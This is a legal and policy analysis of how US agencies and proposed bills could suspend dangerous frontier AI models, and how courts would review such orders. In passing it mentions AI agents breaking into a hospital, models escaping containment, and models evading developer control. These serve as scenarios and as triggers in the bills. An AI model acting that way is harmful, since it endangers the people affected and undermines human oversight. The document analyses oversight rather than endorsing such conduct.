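The effect of a limit also depends on who else is free to train models. Amodei says US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, an order that limited one of them for longer than that would mostly change which company leads. That might be fair if the company had been reckless and its competitors were more careful, but it would not reduce the overall risk if they were just as careless.

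If a limit covered every US company, how long it could safely last would depend on the US lead over China. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US development halted, because the halt would also slow China, which makes much of its progress by copying American models and methods. Under either estimate, a pause could safely last several months but not several years.

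Amodei wants to protect the US lead with three bills, including one on chip security. Mowshowitz (2026) also supports the bills in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A longer pause would need China's cooperation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and check how their owners use them. IFP points out that countries have often refused to sign nuclear arms agreements they could not verify. It says that with today's tools, verifying an AI agreement would probably require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centers.

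## When would a court strike down an AI ban?

A company ordered to take a model offline can ask a federal court to cancel the order. No US court has ruled on such an order for a model in public use, so predictions must be based on cases about other products. Those cases suggest that courts would usually uphold an order backed by a clear statute and a documented danger, and strike down one that relies on a strained reading of an old statute.

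Suppose agents running on a company's newest public model break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital has to cancel surgeries. Two days later a federal agency orders the company to take the model offline for 30 days, starting immediately. The company can keep selling its older models.

### Did Congress authorize the order?

Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example to take "appropriate" measures, but a judge decides how far that discretion extends. An agency that relied on export law would therefore have to persuade a judge that using a chatbot from abroad is an export.

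The major questions doctrine makes the agency's task harder. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency claimed that its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" let it push the whole country away from coal. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because Congress had not clearly authorized such a significant power.

The agency could argue that suspending one model for a month is not a major question. A company with Anthropic's revenue, about $17 billion a quarter, would lose less than $6 billion even if the suspended model earned all of it. But judges also consider how much power the agency is claiming. If the agency's reading of the statute would let it suspend every model for a year, the company can argue that Congress would have had to grant all of that power.

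A court can strike down an order that an agency had no authority to issue, even if the order is short. In August 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued a two-month ban on many evictions, relying on a law about measures such as fumigation and pest control. The Supreme Court let a lower court's ruling end the ban 23 days later.

An emergency alone would not excuse an agency from the major questions doctrine. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the government argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that the Court had already rejected almost the same argument in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), when a majority ruled against a plan to cancel student debt. Only two other justices joined that part of his 2026 opinion. Three more agreed that the emergency powers act does not authorize tariffs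 but did not rely on the doctrine. The three dissenters would have made an exception for foreign affairs, and no majority has decided whether one exists.

The tariff ruling may also be less of an obstacle to a ban than to a tax. The act never mentions tariffs, but it lets the president "prevent or prohibit" certain transactions, and a suspension order fits those words. The agency's problem would be that the act requires a foreign interest, and there is none when the hospital and the developer are both American.

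Under current law, the company would probably win its challenge to the regulator's authority, since no existing power clearly covers the order. If Congress had passed a law allowing emergency suspensions of dangerous AI models, the company would have to rely on its other arguments.

### Did the agency explain its decision?

The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts. An agency must examine the relevant evidence, consider the important aspects of the problem and connect the facts to its choice. The judge does not ask whether a different choice would have been better.

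In the hospital case, the agency would have to show why it blamed the model rather than, for instance, software a customer had built around it. It should also explain why turning off the model's ability to act as an agent would not be enough, and why it let similar models stay online. It has to defend the order with the reasons it gave at the time, and its lawyers cannot add better ones later.

Courts defer more to officials on national security, especially when officials are predicting a danger, but judges still expect some support for the prediction. In 2021 a federal court in Washington blocked the Defense Department from treating the Chinese technology companies Xiaomi and Luokung as Chinese military companies. The department had given Luokung no notice, explanation or chance to respond, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias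 and Rozenshtein, 2026).

A court can also reject a reason that officials made up to hide their real one. The Supreme Court did this in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), which concerned a citizenship question on the census. Roberts wrote that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". If officials had threatened to ruin the company during the week before the suspension, its lawyers would quote those threats as evidence that the stated reason was not the real one.

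Export orders are an exception because the Export Control Reform Act exempts them from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company cannot bring the usual claim that an order is arbitrary. It can still claim that Commerce plainly exceeded its authority, but such claims are unlikely to succeed, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared them to a Hail Mary pass. The company can also bring constitutional claims. Endrias and Rozenshtein point out that these survive even a broad ban on judicial review unless Congress clearly excluded them.

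Under ordinary review, a court would probably uphold the 30-day order if it included a few pages of specific findings. The court would probably strike it down if, like Commerce's June letter to Anthropic, it gave no reasons.

### Can the hearing come later?

The government can sometimes act first and hold a hearing afterward without violating due process. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the Food and Drug Administration had seized shipments of a vitamin supplement 11 times in about two months over a booklet it considered misleading, though nobody had shown that the pills were poisonous. The Supreme Court allowed the seizures, even though they could badly damage the company's business, because the company would get a full court hearing later.

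*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, set a more general test. A judge weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much extra procedure would reduce it, and what the government would lose by waiting.

Losing a month's sales would seriously hurt the AI company, but only financially. Two days after a break-in, investigators may not know exactly what the agents did, so the risk of a mistake could be high. But the government has a strong interest in acting quickly if the same agents could enter another hospital tomorrow. A judge would probably allow an immediate suspension on these facts, but not if the agency had known about the problem for three months and could easily have held a hearing.

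A hearing held after a suspension begins has to come soon enough to be useful. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court accepted that officials could suspend him before a hearing, but it held the suspension unconstitutional because state law did not guarantee him a prompt hearing afterward. He might have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. An agency that suspended an AI model for 30 days and offered a hearing on day 45 would have the same problem.

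The company also needs to know the evidence against it. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it before the president made it give up wind farms near a Navy site. In the AI case, the agency could withhold classified evidence, but it would probably have to share the hospital's unclassified report.

### Is an AI model speech?

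A company would almost certainly argue that the suspension violates the First Amendment. The strength of that argument depends on whether it concerns the model's code and weights or its answers.

Courts first extended First Amendment protection to code in disputes over encryption. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), federal appeals judges in California held that a professor's encryption source code was expressive because cryptographers used it to share ideas. The court withdrew that opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general.

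The Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, took a narrower view in February 2026. Defense Distributed, a company that shares files for 3D-printed guns, had challenged a New Jersey law restricting them. The court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that a company must show how a particular use of the code communicates ideas. It borrowed an analogy from the law professor Orin Kerr, that robbing a bank may be a good way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a free-speech right to do it. Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court in August to review the decision, saying that the appeals courts now disagree.

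A model's weights seem functional by this standard, since people can hardly read them. A researcher who publishes weights for others to study has a better argument than a company that runs them on its own servers. This argument would not help the company much, because the 30-day order does not stop anyone from publishing or discussing the weights.

**Outputs** are a stronger basis for the claim. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies express themselves when they choose and arrange other people's posts. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that AI companies make similar choices when they select training data and design guardrails. The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) add that users have their own right to receive information, whatever its source.

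The main judicial test so far, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, ended without settling whether a chatbot's output is speech. A mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. The judge let the company assert its users' rights but declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. According to the University of San Francisco's *AI and the First Amendment*, the judge drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, which raised the possibility that AI-generated content does not express any human's choice. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*.

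Lyons (2026) concludes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many chatbot outputs are protected speech. That seems right at least for users, who would lose something valuable if the government banned a chatbot for its political answers. But that doesn't mean the government can never shut down a chatbot.

### Why a speech claim might still fail

Even if AI outputs are speech, whether a ban survives depends in large part on why the government imposed it. A law that targets what someone says must normally pass strict scrutiny, meaning the government must prove the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. A law unrelated to the message faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires that it serve an important purpose without restricting substantially more speech than necessary.

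The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is the best precedent for the agency. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law had to satisfy the First Amendment. They applied intermediate scrutiny and unanimously upheld the law, because China might otherwise collect sensitive data about 170 million American users. A court might well uphold a one-month suspension of a chatbot for hacking, since the justices allowed a threatened ban on an app that carries millions of people's speech.

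But Congress itself wrote the TikTok law after years of concern about Chinese control, and the Court stressed that its decision was narrow. An agency acting alone against an American company would be less able to rely on the case.

An older case may help the agency more. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York used a public health law to close an adult bookstore for a year because of prostitution on the premises. The Supreme Court held that the closure did not raise a First Amendment issue, since the state was responding to the prostitution and not the books. The agency could similarly argue that it is responding to a break-in and not to the chatbot's conversations. But a judge might ask why it had to stop the conversations if it could have disabled only the agents.

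A court would be more likely to strike down an order based on the model's dangerous answers. If the agency had suspended the model because it explained how to attack hospitals, the company could argue that the government was censoring information. The agency would need strong evidence that the answers gave attackers real help, and would have to explain why filtering the answers was not enough.

The government also may not use a lawful power to retaliate against someone for protected speech. Judge Lin found that the government had done this to Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit attributed the government's actions to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. In the hospital case, the company would need to connect the suspension to something it had said, such as its chief executive's criticism of the agency. The agency would normally win if it could prove that it would have issued the same order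 anyway, and records from before the criticism would be very useful evidence.

### What if the agency adds a fine?

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases. A fine often triggers that right, but an order to stop doing something usually does not, because such orders historically came from courts that sat without juries.

The Securities and Exchange Commission used its own judge to fine a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury, because a fine is a punishment and securities fraud closely resembles the fraud cases that juries had always decided. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could threaten more than 200 statutes.

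On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) procedure for issuing fines by eight votes to one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The FCC had fined four phone companies a total of about $196 million for failing to protect customers' location data. The justices allowed the procedure because the fines are not binding. A company can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department then has to sue and prove the case to a jury from the beginning. In the meantime, no interest accrues, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid fine against the company.

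If the agency fined the AI company $20 million for carelessly letting its agents into the hospital, a court would probably treat the case like an ordinary negligence suit and require a jury. A fine for breaking a technical containment rule might not need one, since the Supreme Court has allowed agencies to fine employers without a jury for breaking workplace safety rules. Export fines may not need one either, because foreign commerce is a traditional exception to the jury right. An agency that used the FCC's approach would depend on the Justice Department, which could decline to sue.

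None of this would cancel the suspension. A court could throw out the fine and leave the model offline.

### How fast could a court act?

The company could sue on the day it received the order. A customer who lost access could sue too, as Legion LegalTech did in June. But in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court limited federal injunctions to the relief the plaintiffs need, so a customer who won might regain access only for itself.

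A judge can pause the suspension with a temporary restraining order, which usually lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once, or with a preliminary injunction, which can last until the end of the case. The company has to show that it is likely to win and that, without the pause, it would suffer harm a later judgment could not repair. The judge then weighs that harm against the harm a pause would do to others, and considers the public interest.

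xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota gives a sense of the speed. The state had banned AI tools that turn pictures of real people into nude images, starting August 1, 2026. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), xAI asked for a restraining order on July 29 and lost two days later. On September 4 it also lost its request for a preliminary injunction. If the ban had been a 30-day suspension, it would have expired before the second ruling.

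The judge refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification law without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). He ruled this way partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. Mike Masnick objects in Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) that this let the state keep enforcing a badly written law that covers even pictures people make of themselves. The objection has some force, because courts usually treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable harm. But waiting is a known risk, and in February another Minnesota challenger lost an appeal after waiting 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

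A company facing an immediate suspension could avoid that mistake by suing the next morning. It could also argue that its losses are irreparable because it generally cannot recover lost profits from the federal government, even if it wins. Judge Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic in the same month as the Pentagon's formal letters, so a quick injunction is possible. But her final judgment did not come until late August, almost six months after the letters.

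Once the 30-day suspension ends, the government will usually argue that the case is moot, meaning the court has nothing left to decide. Courts make an exception for disputes that end before a court can resolve them and are likely to happen again to the same party. A 30-day suspension easily meets the first condition, because the Supreme Court has treated even two years as too short. To meet the second, the company would need evidence that it will probably face another suspension, such as a warning from an official or its own plans to release a similar model.

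The government also cannot always end a case by withdrawing its order early. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had taken a man off the No Fly List during his lawsuit. The Supreme Court unanimously let the suit continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on for the same reasons. Anthropic might have used this argument after Commerce lifted its controls, but it never sued over them. A company that can offer its product again and still needs the government's goodwill has little reason to continue a lawsuit.

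### The order most likely to survive

An agency that wanted its 30-day order to last could make choices like those in the middle column.

| | More likely to survive | More likely to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A statute that lists suspension as a remedy and covers this model | A new reading of a law about something else |
| Evidence | The hospital's report and activity logs, which the company can see | Secret claims without an unclassified summary |
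| Scope | The agent feature, or the whole model if the feature cannot be separated | Every model the company sells |
| Ending | After 30 days, or earlier if the company passes a stated test | Repeated renewals without new findings |
| Hearing | Within a few days, before an official who did not issue the order | After the suspension has ended |
| Motive | The same standard for competitors | Public attacks on the company's opinions |
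| Fine | Payment only after the government proves its case to a jury | Direct collection by the agency |

The agency can correct most of these defects itself. If a judge rejects the order because its reasons are inadequate or the hearing came too late, officials can issue a corrected order, perhaps within days. But if the statute does not cover the model, only Congress can grant the authority to ban it.

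## What powers would a new federal AI regulator have?

The federal government has no law written specifically to let it order a dangerous AI model offline. Several proposals in Congress would create one, but none had become law by early December 2026. Until one does, federal supervision of frontier models depends mostly on promises from AI companies. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

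### The voluntary arrangements

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, asks developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, so a developer can decline without breaking the law.

The White House Accord of September 29 is also voluntary, but it now has deadlines. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams by then. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

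A company that missed a deadline would not owe a fine, because it would have broken a promise but no law. But the FTC could accuse it of deception if it told customers that it had an auditor when it did not, and Commerce could send it an export control letter, as Under Secretary Kessler hinted in July. The arrangements are therefore less voluntary in practice than they are formally, though a company cannot know in advance what would happen if it refused.

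### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed emergency power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July with four cosponsors. Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers development and internal use as well as deployment, so the secretary could halt a training run or an in-house hacking test.

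The bill uses about the same threshold for a catastrophic risk as California's SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute to it in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

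Most of the bill is about finding such risks early. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Any frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Losing control of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody got hurt, so the bill would cover the Hugging Face breach more clearly than the state laws do.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private firm licensed by Commerce. The verifier would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough that the benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risks. It would have to report at least every six months and alert the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

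There is a gap between those reports and an emergency order. If a verifier found that a model's risks outweighed its benefits but that no catastrophe was imminent, the company would have 14 days to describe what it planned to do. It could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to answer, but the text does not clearly require it to make the fixes the verifier recommended.

The bill also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and lets Commerce raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, increasingly dangerous models would fall below the threshold.

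The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it in September as pending before Energy and Commerce. One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take it up that month and add rules on containing models during tests, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Clearing committee would not have guaranteed a floor vote. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan has since released a revised version. Obernolte has not joined it, though the two are still talking.

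### The other proposals

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verifiers would do much of the testing, as they would under FRONTIER. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

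The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The secretary of commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes an emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

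SAFE goes furthest on the pace of development. Regulators could require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow, or the inputs it uses to develop them. They could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues say this would let regulators ban fully automated AI research. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, so Hugging Face would have had a much easier claim against OpenAI.

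A narrower bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, came out two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. It would require developers to be able to shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

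Senate Majority Leader John Thune has been negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. It would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. When *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described these terms in September, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

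Anthropic has written its own bill, which it circulated confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on October 16. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The table compares the six proposals, using the original July text of the FRONTIER Act. A dash marks a detail missing from the press accounts and sponsors' statements above.

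| | FRONTIER | SAFE AI draft | MONITOR | Lieu–Moran | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary | New regulator in Commerce | Homeland Security | Not settled | A court, at the government's request |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Unacceptable danger before release, or serious and immediate danger | No approval for release | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | Model judged unsafe | Imminent catastrophic risk |
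| Standard of proof | Preliminary determination, then "adequate evidence" at a hearing | – | – | – | – | Government must convince the court |
| Length of a block | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | – | Until approval | – | – | – |
| Appeal | Agency hearing, then federal court in Washington | – | – | – | Federal court | A court is involved from the start |
| Penalty for defying it | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison if willful | Civil penalties | – | Up to $20 million a day | – | – |
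| State laws | Bars new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | – | Overridden | Some overridden |

The treatment of state laws has changed the most. FRONTIER grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws. The July bill limited the override to three subjects, but its effect on California's SB 53 was unclear. Under the bill, states could not "adopt or enforce" laws imposing "new" obligations, which might or might not include obligations in laws already in force. Trahan's revision avoids the problem by leaving stronger state laws in place.

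### A dangerous ability, but no attack yet

Suppose government testers discover on March 1 that a model released in February can write working attacks on software that hospitals use. The company still controls the model, and nobody is known to have misused it.

FRONTIER would probably let the secretary block a model within days, but the secretary would first have to decide that the model could contribute to a large enough disaster. An attack on many hospitals at once could plausibly injure more than 50 people, unlike an attack on one clinic's billing system.

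The company would answer that its model offers nothing new. The bill covers help with cyber weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and it excludes information that people can get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The company would therefore have a good defense if a published hacking manual gave similar help, but probably not if only a competitor's chatbot did. This distinction matters because Anthropic's main argument for Fable was that less capable models could find the same flaws.

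The secretary could arguably act without an attack, because the bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to be present or impending, not the catastrophe. The company could reply that every existing risk is present, so this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless. A court might agree, so the secretary would have a stronger case if there were signs that hackers were trying to use the model.

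The secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if there was no time. A provisional order would take effect when the company received it, and the company would have 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary would have to decide within 30 days of that request, after showing the company all the information behind the order and proving that "adequate evidence" supports it. The secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it with new findings. The company could use the ordinary route to court only after the final order was issued.

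The secretary could limit an order to certain users, uses or means of access instead of taking the whole model offline. An order could also apply only until the company added a particular safeguard. An order would also cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the company could not evade it by renaming the model.

**The SAFE AI draft** offers two chances to stop the model. First, its evaluators might have found the ability before February and asked the secretary to block the release. But most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after enactment, so if Congress passed it in spring 2027, this option would not exist until fall 2028. Second, the draft includes an emergency power that would take effect almost immediately. The final wording would determine whether an unused ability counts as an "immediate danger," and the company could fairly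 argue that it does not.

**The Lieu–Moran bill** would probably not help yet. It is aimed at emergencies such as a loss of control, so it fits the escapes of summer 2026 much better than this case, in which the company can still switch its model off. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would write rules on which companies, models and security incidents the bill covers. If those rules required an actual incident, officials would have to wait for the first attack.

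### Approval before release, or a power to stop models later?

The best argument for requiring approval before deployment is that nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. An approval requirement also makes the company, which knows the model best, prove that the model is safe. Maloy said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

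Opponents can point out that testing before release can miss problems, as it did with Fable 5's safeguards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also warns that a pre-release requirement is only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. An agency with too few testers would have to delay every release or approve models it had barely examined.

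The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favors FRONTIER's approach, in which licensed private verifiers monitor the companies and the Commerce Department steps in only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. This would keep the government out of routine releases, but it would offer little protection when the first sign of danger comes after a model's weights are public.

A regulator would need the power to stop models even if they required approval first, because it would sometimes approve a model by mistake. Whether to require approval as well is an open question. The case for it is strongest for open-weight models and for models that might give serious help with biological weapons. It is weaker for an ordinary update to a hosted chatbot, which the company can withdraw within hours.

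### An agency's order, or a judge's?

The proposals differ on who would rule on AI products that may be too dangerous to release. Under the June discussion draft, a state or federal attorney general could go to court if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. FRONTIER gave the decision to the secretary of commerce. Anthropic's draft would give it back to a judge.

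A judge has no stake in the government's quarrels with a company, which is an advantage given that a federal court has already found that officials retaliated against an AI developer. Requiring the government to present its evidence first would also have exposed any weakness in the case against Fable before customers lost access.

The case for an agency is that it can act on incomplete evidence and its staff may understand the technology. Aviation and nuclear regulators issue emergency orders themselves for these reasons. Judges can also act quickly, sometimes within a day, but a judge who has never seen a model's test results may hesitate to shut down a product that millions of people use.

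FRONTIER's main weakness is how long it delays judicial review. No court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. If the secretary instead let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, the ordinary review would never happen. The bill makes an exception for claims that the act itself, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. That exception might not cover a company that believed the secretary was punishing it for criticism, because the company would be objecting to the motive for one order.

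Congress could fix this without giving up speed by letting the secretary act first and allowing the company to go before a judge within a week.

### An imminent catastrophe, or an unreasonable risk?

Safety advocates criticized Anthropic's draft as weaker than FRONTIER. They had reason to, because the draft combines a demanding threshold with a court proceeding and would not require evaluators to be licensed. As a developer, Anthropic also has an obvious interest in a rule that makes the government wait for an imminent catastrophe, since that rule would rarely apply to it. Anthropic's reply, as reported by The Next Web, addressed a different complaint, about the override of state laws. The company said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

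But FRONTIER uses nearly the same threshold, and has drawn similar criticism. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay that otherwise welcomes the bill, objects that the government would learn about many incidents but could act only on large ones. For example, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach, but the damage was far below $1 billion, so the secretary could have stopped the tests only by finding that the next escape might be catastrophic.

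The strongest argument for a high threshold is that it limits officials as well as companies. A secretary who had to describe a specific disaster would find it harder to block a model for political reasons. Companies could also more easily predict when the power would apply. Complaints about vagueness helped defeat New York's ban on releases that created an "unreasonable risk".

An unreasonable-risk standard would allow officials to act earlier and to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers. Drug regulators already make such judgments when they stop trials. The standard would also cover serious harms that fall short of catastrophe, such as repeated thefts from small businesses by an AI agent.

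A law could use both standards. It could let officials suspend a whole model only when a catastrophe is imminent, but let them order a company to repair a test environment or switch off one feature when the risk is unreasonable.

### Partial restrictions, or an off switch?

FRONTIER allows graduated remedies, including partial restrictions, but only after the secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk. A company whose containment was merely careless would face no order, but it could suddenly lose its main product if the danger grew.

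The Lieu–Moran bill sensibly lets Homeland Security "otherwise limit" a model as well as shut it down. Regulators can be reluctant to use a drastic power, as the FAA was with the 737 MAX, and if their only choice is between a shutdown and nothing, they may do nothing for too long. Supporters of a shutdown-only power can respond that an emergency is a bad time to design a partial restriction, because officials may not know which feature is dangerous and users may find ways around a filter. A shutdown is also easy to verify.

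Either kind of order needs a penalty large enough to make a company obey. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $185 million a day from July to September, so FRONTIER's maximum fine of $10 million a day would be about 5% of that. A company might earn more by leaving a popular model online than it would pay in fines. The threat of prison for anyone who willfully defied the order would probably matter more to its executives.

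### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to protect regulators from political pressure by giving a commission's members fixed terms and letting the president remove them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this for the FTC in 1935. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without giving such a reason, which led to *Trump v. Slaughter*. Since that case, Congress can no longer count on limits on removal to keep an AI commission independent.

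The main bills would not make the new regulator independent of the president. They would put it in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the secretary would appoint the under secretary for AI security, who would write the rules and license the verifiers. In an emergency, the secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could ignore the advice.

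This arrangement is defensible because blocking a leading model could affect national security and a large part of the economy, and voters can hold a president, unlike a commissioner, responsible for the decision. The danger is favoritism, since a president could press the secretary to block a critic's model or to leave a supporter's dangerous model alone.

FRONTIER relies on procedure to reduce that danger. The secretary would have to give written reasons, state what the company must do to end the order, and notify Congress within three days. Final orders would be public. When Commerce restricted Fable, it did not publish its reasons or any conditions for restart. The bill's rules do more to prevent an unjustified order than to prevent favoritism toward a supporter, because nothing in the bill lets a court make the secretary issue an emergency order.

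The bill would also bar every other part of the government, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this process. That clause appears to be aimed at orders like the one in June, but it has a large loophole. It would not apply if Commerce gave a different reason for restricting a model, such as the chance that a foreign military would use it. Officials might then find it easier to act on a vaguer danger than on a catastrophic one.

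### Staff, money and capture

*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another essay on the legislation, argues that it provides too little for the people who would enforce it. The bill's text supports this criticism, since it mentions the under secretary's appointment in a list of definitions and gives the office no budget or special hiring power. Commerce could charge developers fees, but only to pay for a registration system.

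Other proposals address funding more directly. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office set aside $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, subject to later spending bills. In June the House Science Committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). For comparison, Anthropic took in $100 million about every 13 hours last summer. The regulator has to recruit from the same small group of experts as developers do, though it does not need to match their budgets.

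Private verifiers would ease the shortage of government staff, but their customers would be the companies they assess. A verifier known to be strict might lose business to a lenient one. FRONTIER tries to prevent this by requiring verifiers to show independence from the industry and by revoking the licenses of those that approve unsafe models. However, it also gives them almost complete immunity from lawsuits. Victims could sue a verifier only over deaths or serious physical injuries, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. The immunity may persuade firms to enter a risky business, but it removes one of their main reasons to be careful.

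The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. SAFE's embedded evaluators would be more independent in that they would not rely on the companies for fees. But people who work beside a company's staff every day can come to share its outlook or hope for a job there. Congress could require evaluators to rotate between companies and to wait a year or two before joining one.
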